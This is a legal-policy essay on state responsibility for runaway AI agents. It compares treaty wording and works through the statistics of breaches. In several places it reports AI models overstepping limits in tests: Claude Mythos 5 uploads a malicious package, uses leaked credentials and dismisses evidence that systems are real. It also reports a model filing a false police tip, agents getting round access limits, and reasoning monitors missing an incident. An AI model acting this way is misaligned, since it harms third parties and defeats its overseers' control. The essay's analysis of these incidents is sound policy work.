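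California partly fills that gap. Its governor vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024, but a narrower 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Bills in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. None has passed, so they show only that legislators consider such measures feasible.

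Incident reports go to European and national authorities under the AI Act, and to California's emergency services office under the Californian law. Neither law requires anyone to warn a foreign government outside the EU. State B could therefore be the last to learn that the agent was on its servers, even if the company reported the escape on time.

### A standard that changes within months

Customary law usually forms slowly, through consistent practice that states accept as law. A standard of care can change faster, because a tribunal asks what was reasonable with the knowledge and technology available at the time. State A could not defend its use of a 2024 test merely because that test had once been the best available. A tribunal also should not blame State A for failing to use a test invented after the escape.

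Common practice is useful evidence of what is reasonable, but it should not be conclusive, especially when a few governments and companies set it. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable after the tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

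For AI, a tribunal would do better to examine how State A keeps its rules current than to compare the state's tests with a fixed list. It could ask whether the regulator reviews its requirements when new evidence appears, and whether it can change them without waiting years for legislation. For example, since OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, every host state has had reason to know that an agent can escape during testing. A regulator that was still examining only public releases by the end of 2026 would need a good reason for doing so.

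## How do arms control, space and AI agreements word the state's duty?

State A and State B could remove much of this uncertainty by signing a treaty, and they could take its wording from existing ones. Since the 1960s governments have made treaties about nuclear tests, weapons, satellites and emissions, and what a state must answer for depends heavily on the verbs these treaties use. Recent AI texts use many of the same verbs, but most of these texts impose weaker duties.

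The table gives the key words of four arms control treaties.

| Treaty | Key words | Whose conduct they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | "never under any circumstances" | The state's own |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | "prohibit" and "not permit" | Private people in its territory or places under its control, and its nationals abroad |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article I | "never under any circumstances" | The state's own |
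| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | Anyone in its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Article I | "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" | The state's own, and anyone's in places under its jurisdiction or control |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force), Article I | "not to carry out" and "to prohibit and prevent" | The same |

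### Separate duties for governments and private people

In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The article does not mention reasonable effort, so a state whose army uses nerve gas is in breach whatever precautions its ministers took. Each party must also destroy any chemical weapons it owns and, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, any in places under its jurisdiction and control. That wording would cover a stock made there by a private group.

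Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit private persons from doing anything the Convention forbids to states, to back the ban with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its nationals abroad. These are obligations of result, and they are easy to check because they depend on whether the state has enacted the law. The party must also "not permit" any prohibited activity in a place under its control, which is harder to interpret. "Permit" can mean "knowingly allow", and on that reading a government that did not know about a secret laboratory would not be in breach.

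Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, rejects this passive reading and argues that "not permit" is as strict as "prevent" in the Biological Weapons Convention. The argument is partly convincing, because a government that never looked for illegal laboratories could hardly claim that it did not permit them. But a duty to act does not require a state to guarantee that no violation occurs. Sims judges states by whether they have comprehensive laws, can detect and punish offenders, and bind their own officials as well as everyone else. British campaigners secured the inclusion of officials in 1995, when the government agreed to apply its chemical weapons bill to people in the service of the Crown.

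Early practice under Article VII also concerned laws more than outcomes. By February 2003, only 82 parties (55 per cent) had reported their legislation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and only 42 had laws covering all key areas. Of the 86 that answered a questionnaire, 11 had no legislation to enforce the bans in Article I. Sims counted the states that had not reported as non-compliant, without having to show that anyone had made weapons there.

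### Does "prevent" promise an outcome?

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to "prevent" biological weapons, not to prevent them outright. One state could argue that this is an obligation of conduct, which it meets by taking the measures that seemed necessary. Another could answer that if somebody developed a weapon anyway, the measures were plainly not enough.

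State A has the better argument. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, says that the necessary measures depend on each party's circumstances and legal system. That flexibility suits a duty of care better than a guarantee. A factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses stronger language, advising states to take measures "to guarantee compliance" with the Convention. But the measures it describes are legislative and administrative, and Article IV does not contain the word "guarantee".

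The limited state practice points the same way. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The attack failed because the sect had used a harmless strain. Japan had been a party to the Convention for more than ten years, yet no other party appears to have accused it of breaching Article IV. This silence is weak evidence, because the intended victims lived in Japan, so other states had little reason to complain.

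Merriam notes that the law on biological weapons had focused for decades on what states did, and that private attackers were a newer problem. The UN Security Council addressed them in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private people who try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Although the Council was dealing with the worst weapons and had the power to bind all UN members, it required states to pass and enforce laws, not to guarantee that no terrorist would ever succeed.

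The nuclear test ban treaties use stricter wording. In Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, each party undertakes "to prohibit and prevent" any nuclear explosion in places under its jurisdiction or control. The words about necessary measures appear only in Article III, on national implementation. Article III can be read as explaining what "prevent" requires, which would make the duty to prevent one of effort. But the drafters left "take any necessary measures" out of Article I, so there is a reasonable argument that the parties promised the outcome.

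Nobody has had to settle the point, because only governments have ever set off nuclear explosions. A government takes little risk in giving a guarantee when private people cannot realistically obtain the material and build the device. State A would take a larger risk in giving one for AI agents, because companies build most of them.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. This was an obligation of result, but scientists could not predict the yield of a new device exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowed for technical uncertainty without replacing the fixed limit with a duty of reasonable care.

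### Responsibility for private activities in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further than the arms control treaties in making states answer for companies. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private companies to operate there. They compromised on Article VI, under which states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private entity carries them out. States must also ensure that these activities conform to the treaty, and private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

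Lawyers disagree about how much responsibility Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty places on the state. On the broader view, a company's conduct counts as the state's under the treaty, even without proof that the state had effective control over it. On the narrower view, the state is responsible only for poor authorisation or supervision. The broader view fits the text better, because the article mentions responsibility for the activities separately from the duty to assure that they comply with the treaty.

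The difference would matter if a company ignored its own government. In January 2018 the American company Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the US regulator had refused permission. The company later paid a $900,000 penalty. On the narrower view, the United States would have a good defence, because it had required authorisation and punished the company for launching without it. But if a private satellite had carried a nuclear weapon, which the treaty bans from orbit, the United States would be in breach on the broader view, even though it had refused permission.

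If State A and State B used the wording of Article VI in a treaty against AI self-copying, State B would not need to show that State A directed the company. The Outer Space Treaty does not define a "national activity", but the two states would have to, because an agent might have developers in one country, servers in another and a user in a third.

### Paying for damage without a breach

Article VI concerns responsibility for breaking the treaty's rules. The 1972 Liability Convention covers damage, and can require a state to pay even if it has broken no rule. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable" to pay compensation, however carefully it acted. If the object damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. The stricter rule protects people under a satellite's path,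 who have accepted no risk and cannot protect themselves, whereas satellite operators have chosen to be in space.

"Launching state" includes a state that launches the object or procures the launch, and a state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Several states may therefore be liable for one satellite, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A state can also bring a claim against the launching state even if its citizens have not first sued in that state's courts.

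The main test came when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Nobody was injured, but the Canadian authorities spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris. In January 1979 Canada claimed about C$6 million, for only the extra costs of the operation. It relied on the Liability Convention and also argued that the debris had violated its sovereignty, which is a claim of breach.

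Canada's claim was hard to fit within the Liability Convention's definition of "damage", which covers loss of life, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, but does not mention clean-up. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making parts of its territory unfit for use. Nobody ruled on this argument, because Canada and the Soviet Union settled in April 1981. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability, and the settlement did not mention the Convention. The settlement is therefore a useful example of a state paying for an accident, but it is little help in interpreting the Convention.

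This kind of liability lets the state continue the activity. After paying Canada, the Soviet Union was still free to launch reactors, though it might have had to stop if a treaty had banned them. An AI treaty that only required states to pay for damage caused by runaway agents would not set a red line, because State A could treat the payments as a cost of hosting the industry.

States have rarely accepted this burden outside space law. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) observed that state liability was accepted "essentially in the case of outer space activities", and that elsewhere the operator normally pays. The principles follow that pattern. They have the same scope as the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, and hold that innocent victims should not have to bear the loss from accidents that happen even when a state has fully complied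 with its duty of prevention.

Under Principle 4, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), the state should make the operator liable without proof of fault. It should also require insurance or another financial guarantee, set up industry funds where appropriate, and ensure that extra money is available if these are not enough. The General Assembly only commended the principles to governments, so a state does not break international law merely by ignoring Principle 4. A careless state can still be responsible for breaching its duty of prevention, because the International Law Commission kept claims for compensation under the principles separate from claims of state responsibility.

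The principles would help State B because their definition of damage includes the cost of reasonable response measures, which would cover the kind of clean-up that Canada had to fit under "property". But like the prevention articles, they cover only physical consequences, which makes them hard to apply to idle copies on a server.

They also define the operator as whoever was in command or control when the incident occurred. The company might reply that it had lost control of the agent before any damage happened. The Commission's commentary offers an answer, since it also mentions overall supervision and benefit from the activity. An AI treaty would do better to name the developer or deployer directly.

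The law may be moving towards wider strict liability. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice refused to apply the "polluter pays" principle directly between states where no treaty provides for it. But it left open whether forms of strict liability for hazardous but lawful acts are developing, so State B could not safely rely on such liability.

### Targets and plans in the climate treaties

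The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 imposed an obligation of result even though the outcome depended on millions of private people. Under Article 3, developed countries had to "ensure" that their emissions did not exceed fixed amounts, which for 2008 to 2012 averaged 5 per cent below their 1990 levels. These amounts covered emissions from private factories and cars, so a government could not use those emissions to excuse a missed target. The International Court of Justice confirmed that missing a target may be an internationally wrongful act.

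In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber read a "responsibility to ensure" as a duty of due diligence, so the word "ensure" does not by itself create an obligation of result. The Kyoto Protocol applied the word to a numerical emissions limit that each state could calculate and others could check. Governments whose own policies failed could still comply by buying emission units from other countries. State A would have no such option after an agent had copied itself.

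Guarantees can also lead states to leave a treaty. In December 2011, with its emissions far above its target, Canada announced that it would leave the Protocol. By leaving, it avoided the compliance system's consequences for missing the target.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states set their own targets. The first sentence of Article 4(2) provides that each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive climate plans. The Court classified this as a procedural obligation and an obligation of result, so a state that files no plan is in breach at once. Under the second sentence, parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving those plans. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that misses its target may still have complied if it did its best.

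The Court held that each plan a state files must be more demanding than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", and that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It rejected some governments' argument that the content of the plans was entirely up to them. The Court relied partly on Article 4(3), which it considered prescriptive even though the article uses "will" instead of the usual "shall".

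It read the older UN climate convention, which requires developed countries to adopt national policies, in a similar way. A country cannot comply by adopting a policy as a mere formality, because the policy must be able to achieve the required goal. If an AI treaty required State A to file an annual plan for controlling its agents, State A would breach it by filing late and, on this reasoning, by filing a plan that could not work.

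### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is meant to be legally binding, but it enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025, more than a dozen parties had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but too few had ratified it.

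The Convention mainly requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. Under Article 4, these must be measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with each party's human rights obligations. Article 5 is looser and requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. A state would need genuine measures, but it would not be in breach simply because somebody used an AI system to disrupt an election.

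The Convention treats private companies more lightly than governments. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the Convention's main duties to those companies or by taking other appropriate measures. The Convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

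Article 16(4) is the provision closest to an AI red line. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The obligation is procedural, so a state that never made the assessment would be in breach, but one that considered a ban and decided against it would probably have complied.

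### Bans on companies in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain AI practices and has applied since February 2025. As adopted in 2024, it lists eight, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Most of the prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

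The ban on manipulation covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company therefore cannot defend itself merely by saying it did not intend to manipulate anyone. This resembles responsibility for what the system does, although what the ban prohibits is still people's conduct in selling or using the system.

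A company's strict liability does not make the state responsible for the company's breach. If a French company used a prohibited system, France would not automatically have broken EU law. France has to appoint authorities, set penalties and enforce the rules, and the European Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice if it failed to. But if French police used live facial recognition in public outside the exceptions, France itself would be in breach.

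The AI Act is EU legislation and gives countries outside the Union no rights under international law, so State B could not invoke it against an EU member. State B could, however, copy the Act's division of duties.

### The Paris Call and statements on human control

The declaration of 9 November is called the Paris Declaration on the Dutch government's website and the Paris Call on the French president's. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation". Policy makers, researchers and developers jointly promise only to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The text also groups governments and companies together, so it would be hard to determine who had broken the promise even if it were binding.

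The Dutch government labels the text a "diplomatic statement", which suggests that the signatories did not intend to create legal duties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and outside testing "where appropriate", but that the document set no deadlines or common risk limits. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the document lacked means of enforcement.

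American and Chinese leaders have come closer to naming a red line, though in even less binding language. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026).

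A spoken or informal promise can bind a state. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had bound itself to end atmospheric nuclear tests through public statements by its president and ministers. But the Court relied on France's clear intention to be bound. Affirming a need only expresses an opinion about what is desirable, and Bessent's remark summarized a conversation, so neither is likely to show that intention.

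If the two countries turned the nuclear statement into a treaty, it could work like Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because each government makes its own launch decisions and would have no private companies to supervise. The broader agreement that Bessent described would be harder to apply, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

### Article I of the draft superintelligence agreement

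The strictest AI text is a proposed treaty that no government has adopted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

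Article I opens with a ban on the state's own conduct. Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means. Treaties usually use "shall not", but a tribunal would probably treat the present tense as binding, much as the ICJ treated "will" in the Paris Agreement. Because of the word "seek", a state can breach the ban before it succeeds, which is essential when success might kill everyone. The word also makes the state's aim relevant, and governments are unlikely to admit to that aim.

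Article II of the draft deals with this through a presumption. If AI development both lacks explicit authorisation from the treaty's technical body and violates the limits in Article IV, the parties must assume that it aims at superintelligence. The text provides no way to rebut this presumption, so a government laboratory that secretly trained a very large translation model would be in breach even if it could prove that the model was only for translation.

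If a private company carried out the development, the presumption establishes what the development was for but does not attribute the company's conduct to the state. State B would have to rely on the next clause, under which each party "prohibits and prevents all such development" within its borders and jurisdictions. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this clause does not mention necessary measures. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and another article of the draft requires only "reasonable efforts". These are strong reasons to read the clause as a guarantee. State A could still cite the ICJ's judgment on genocide, which treated a duty to prevent as one of conduct.

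A finding of breach might be worthless once somebody had built a superintelligence, so the clause on earlier steps matters more. A party may neither carry out nor permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". "Materially advance" would be very vague by itself, but "as described in this Agreement" ties it to the numerical limits and research restrictions in later articles. "Permit" raises the same problem as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. State A would plainly be in breach if it licensed a prohibited project, and probably if it made no effort to look for one. It is less clear that State A permits a project that a company has hidden from competent inspectors.

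The opening paragraph of Article I also requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to stop development in countries outside the treaty. This clause could not legalise an otherwise unlawful attack on a non-party. Each party must also carry out all the agreement's other obligations and verification arrangements, so failing to submit a required report would breach both Article I and the article that requires it.

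### Compute limits as a substitute for behaviour

Article IV sets numerical limits for the general ban, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Parties may not conduct or permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training of an existing model above 10²³. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ requires advance notice to the technical body and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

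Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what systems can do. They chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, whereas operations are fairly easy to count. This makes a breach much easier to establish. State A's own laboratory exceeds the limit if it performs 2 × 10²⁴ operations without authorisation, and nobody has to decide whether the resulting model is dangerous.

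The rules on private training are less consistent. State A must "not permit" a company to exceed the limits, but it must also report every training run above 10²² before it starts, including private runs. Read literally, the duty to report is a guarantee, and State A breaches it if a company trains in secret. But a different paragraph requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it. The drafters therefore expected some runs to escape notice, so they may not have meant every hidden run to put the state in breach, and they should have made this clear.

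Article V's hardware rules combine different duties more clearly. Each party "ensures" that every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors is in a declared facility. It must register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. For smaller groups of chips, it need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect anyone combining them. The difference makes sense because a large cluster is expensive and easier to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

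A state can comply with a numerical limit while the danger grows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations at the start would need only about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, barely enough to require approval. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise notes that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

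In response, the draft restricts research into better methods and lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

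## Can a state guarantee how AI systems behave, and should it answer if it cannot?

A government can fairly safely promise to limit computing power, because inspectors can count chips. Promising that no AI agent will ever copy itself without permission is riskier, because a government could be sure of keeping that promise only if companies could predict and control what their agents do. In 2026, leading developers and a government laboratory failed to do so.

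### Why nobody can fully predict a trained model

Programmers train a model rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. During training, software adjusts billions of weights until the model's answers score well, and the programmers then observe how it behaves. Instructions and further training can make bad behaviour rarer, but the model may still act differently in a situation that nobody tested.

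Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, met this problem in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access and were asked to break into a fictional target, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which models got into real systems. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

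Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no single root cause for this habit in the model's training, and its checks before release had not shown that the model could behave so badly. The company has since added tests for this behaviour. When it recreated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. But Anthropic does not know how well such simulations predict real conduct, and it calls designing representative tests an open research problem.

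Government experts have also failed to anticipate how AI agents behave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The Record reported its admission that the agent's activities were "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The institute is part of the British government, so if the United Kingdom had guaranteed that no AI system in its territory would do this, its own specialists' tests would have put it in breach.

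Published weights also make a guarantee difficult, because State A would be guaranteeing what strangers do with software that it can no longer change. Once a company has released the weights, anyone can copy them, retrain the model to remove its restrictions and run it on private machines. State A can fine the company and close the download page, but it cannot delete the copies or correct their faults. A government has far more control over a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

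### The October 2026 incidents

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed less serious failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

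The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police and was on a page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, including this one. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

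The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October according to the police, or on 8 October according to Anthropic. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The department also said that technology companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to prevent such submissions, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). This wording nearly matches the Vienna Convention's on protecting embassies, and it describes a duty of care, not a guarantee. The complaint about the delay is different, because a company has much more control over how often it checks its records and how fast it reports what it finds. State A could safely accept a strict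 deadline for passing on a report, even if it could not promise there would never be anything to report.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, which seems fair for the tip that ended up in a spam folder. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tried them, but it has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. That decision suggests that the company trusts removing internet access more than it trusts training to prevent such cases.

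### The chance of a perfect record

Even a very reliable agent will eventually fail if people run it often enough. Suppose each run crosses the red line with probability *p*. The chance that one run does not cross it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of *n* runs does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected number of breaches is *n* × *p*.

The table applies this to a billion runs, which a popular agent could reach quickly. The last column gives the number of failure-free test runs a developer would need to be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than the figure in the first column. That number is about 3 divided by *p*.

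| Chance of a breach in each run | Expected breaches in a billion runs | Chance of no breach | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Practically zero | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | About 0.005% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | About 37% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | About 99% | 300 billion |

At a failure rate of one in 100 million, State A would almost certainly break a guarantee, probably about ten times. It would need agents a thousand times more reliable to have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the guarantee. It would also struggle to show that its agents were that reliable, because nobody could run 300 billion tests that all resembled real use.

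The actual failure rate is hard to determine. According to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026), Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. When the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, it found seven such runs in total, or about one in 69 million. The second rate appears far lower mainly because the wider search added many transcripts from other kinds of work, including many with no sign of internet access.

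The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every run, which is untrue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at UK AISI. At a breach rate of one in 100 million, a billion runs would be expected to produce ten breaches, only one more than those 43 runs did. A state whose systems have a very low average breach rate could therefore still break its guarantee because of one badly designed test.

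### Failures with a common cause

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. But millions of runs may use the same model, and a hidden flaw in that model would affect all of them.

Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes a breach in one run in a million, and that without the flaw it never causes one. The average probability of a breach in each run is still one in 100 million, and the expected number of breaches in a billion runs is still ten. But State A now has a 99 per cent chance of no breaches and a 1 per cent chance of about 1,000. It might keep its guarantee for years, conclude that the guarantee was safe to give, and then breach it a thousand times in a month.

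Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. If a model attempts something prohibited once in 10,000 runs and a monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, the combined failure rate is one in 100 million, but only if the two fail independently. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Its newer live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this behaviour.

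On the other hand, one precaution can prevent many failures when they have the same cause. All seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents took place in tests from the same partner, and the company believes that none would have occurred if the partner had isolated those tests from the internet as planned. A regulator that checked for isolation, one of the more obvious AI due diligence measures, could have prevented all four incidents. It could not have prevented failures whose cause nobody had yet discovered.

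State A can therefore make breaches much rarer, but it cannot honestly promise that there will be none while its companies run powerful agents on a large scale.

### Why a careful state might still do too much

It is harsh to blame a government that did everything reasonable, which seems to favour an obligation of conduct. But there is a good economic argument from the law of accidents for making the government answer anyway.

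*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares two rules for people who cause accidents. Under negligence, they pay for the harm only if they were careless, whereas under strict liability they always pay for it. Both rules can give drivers a reason to drive carefully. But careful drivers still hit some pedestrians, and because they do not pay for those accidents under negligence, they ignore that risk when deciding how much to drive and may take trips they have little reason to take. Strict liability gives them a reason to consider how often they drive as well as how carefully.

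For AI agents, the number of runs corresponds to the miles driven. Expected harm is roughly the number of runs, times the chance of failure per run, times the damage per failure. A diligence rule gives State A a reason to lower the chance of failure, but little reason to limit the number of runs once it has met the standard.

Suppose a deployment would bring State A benefits of 4, that reasonable care costs 1, and that even with this care the expected harm to other states is 5. Under a diligence rule, State A takes care, pays nothing for the remaining harm and gains 3, so it goes ahead, even though the deployment causes a net loss of 2 across all states. If State A had to compensate the other states in full, it would bear that loss itself and cancel the deployment. It would still go ahead with deployments that bring a net benefit. If the remaining harm were only 2, for example, State A would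 gain 1 after paying for it.

The argument depends on State A expecting to pay for most of the harm. With a harm of 5, the deployment remains profitable unless State A expects to pay more than 3, or 60 per cent of the harm. If victims can rarely trace an agent to its source, or State A can ignore their claims, a strict rule may have no more effect than a diligence rule.

International due diligence is also somewhat broader than negligence in Shavell's model. The International Court of Justice treated granting licences and subsidies as conduct that could itself be wrongful, so a tribunal could ask whether State A should have allowed the deployment at all. But the tribunal would probably hesitate to condemn a carefully regulated project just because the foreign harm exceeded the domestic benefit, which is the case where the two rules lead to different outcomes.

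American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that it is a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon. This matters for AI agents, which are becoming common. If each run carries a small risk that care cannot remove, the case for strict liability is stronger with a billion runs than with a handful.

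Strict liability has drawbacks even in theory. Victims can often reduce accidents too, and Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives. If State B expected full compensation, it might connect too many fragile systems to the internet. Shavell concluded that strict liability is the better choice when restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. That condition seems to hold for State A's agents, because no one can reasonably expect State B to stay offline.

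The argument shows why State A should pay for the remaining harm, but State A could owe that payment without having broken any rule, as under the Liability Convention. The prospect of paying also deters governments only up to a point. No sum can compensate the dead, and a government that risked a catastrophe might not survive to pay for it. For harm on that scale, a duty to pay afterwards is a poor substitute for a ban on the risky activity.

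### Can a state owe the impossible?

Opponents of a guarantee can appeal to the old legal maxim that nobody is bound to do the impossible. If no government can make AI agents perfectly reliable, it seems pointless to declare a government in breach whenever an agent fails.

But State A can comply with a guarantee without perfecting its agents, by running fewer of them, keeping them off the internet or refusing to license them. A government that says it cannot guarantee the outcome often means that it cannot do so while keeping the industry it wants. That may be a good reason not to give the guarantee, but a state that knowingly gives it has agreed to carry the risk. Whether force majeure could excuse a particular failure is a separate question.

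The objection is much stronger for weights that are already public. State A cannot recall them, and even a total ban on AI companies would not remove the copies. Requiring State A to guarantee how those copies behave would punish it for something that no present policy can change. The duty would make more sense if it applied to future decisions to publish weights, which governments can still control.

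### Would states join, and would they report incidents?

A strict treaty might also deter the states whose participation matters most. The United States and China host most of the leading AI companies, so they would risk more by guaranteeing how those companies behave than a state with no AI industry would. States that did join might later leave, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

Drafters can make a treaty easier for states to accept by requiring them to guarantee only a few outcomes, or by capping compensation. The two main space powers of the 1970s accepted absolute liability for damage on the ground, but the damage from a widely used AI agent is harder to imagine than the damage from one satellite. Negotiators may well have to choose between a strict treaty without the main AI powers and a looser one that includes them.

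The danger that governments would hide incidents is probably the most serious objection, because outsiders know so little. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records but did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. If every escape put State A in breach, it would be admitting a breach each time it reported an escape to State B, and its officials might prefer to ask companies fewer questions.

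A diligence rule reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a report may also reveal carelessness. Companies already delay disclosure even without a treaty. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini model gained access to three real companies' websites by guessing during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

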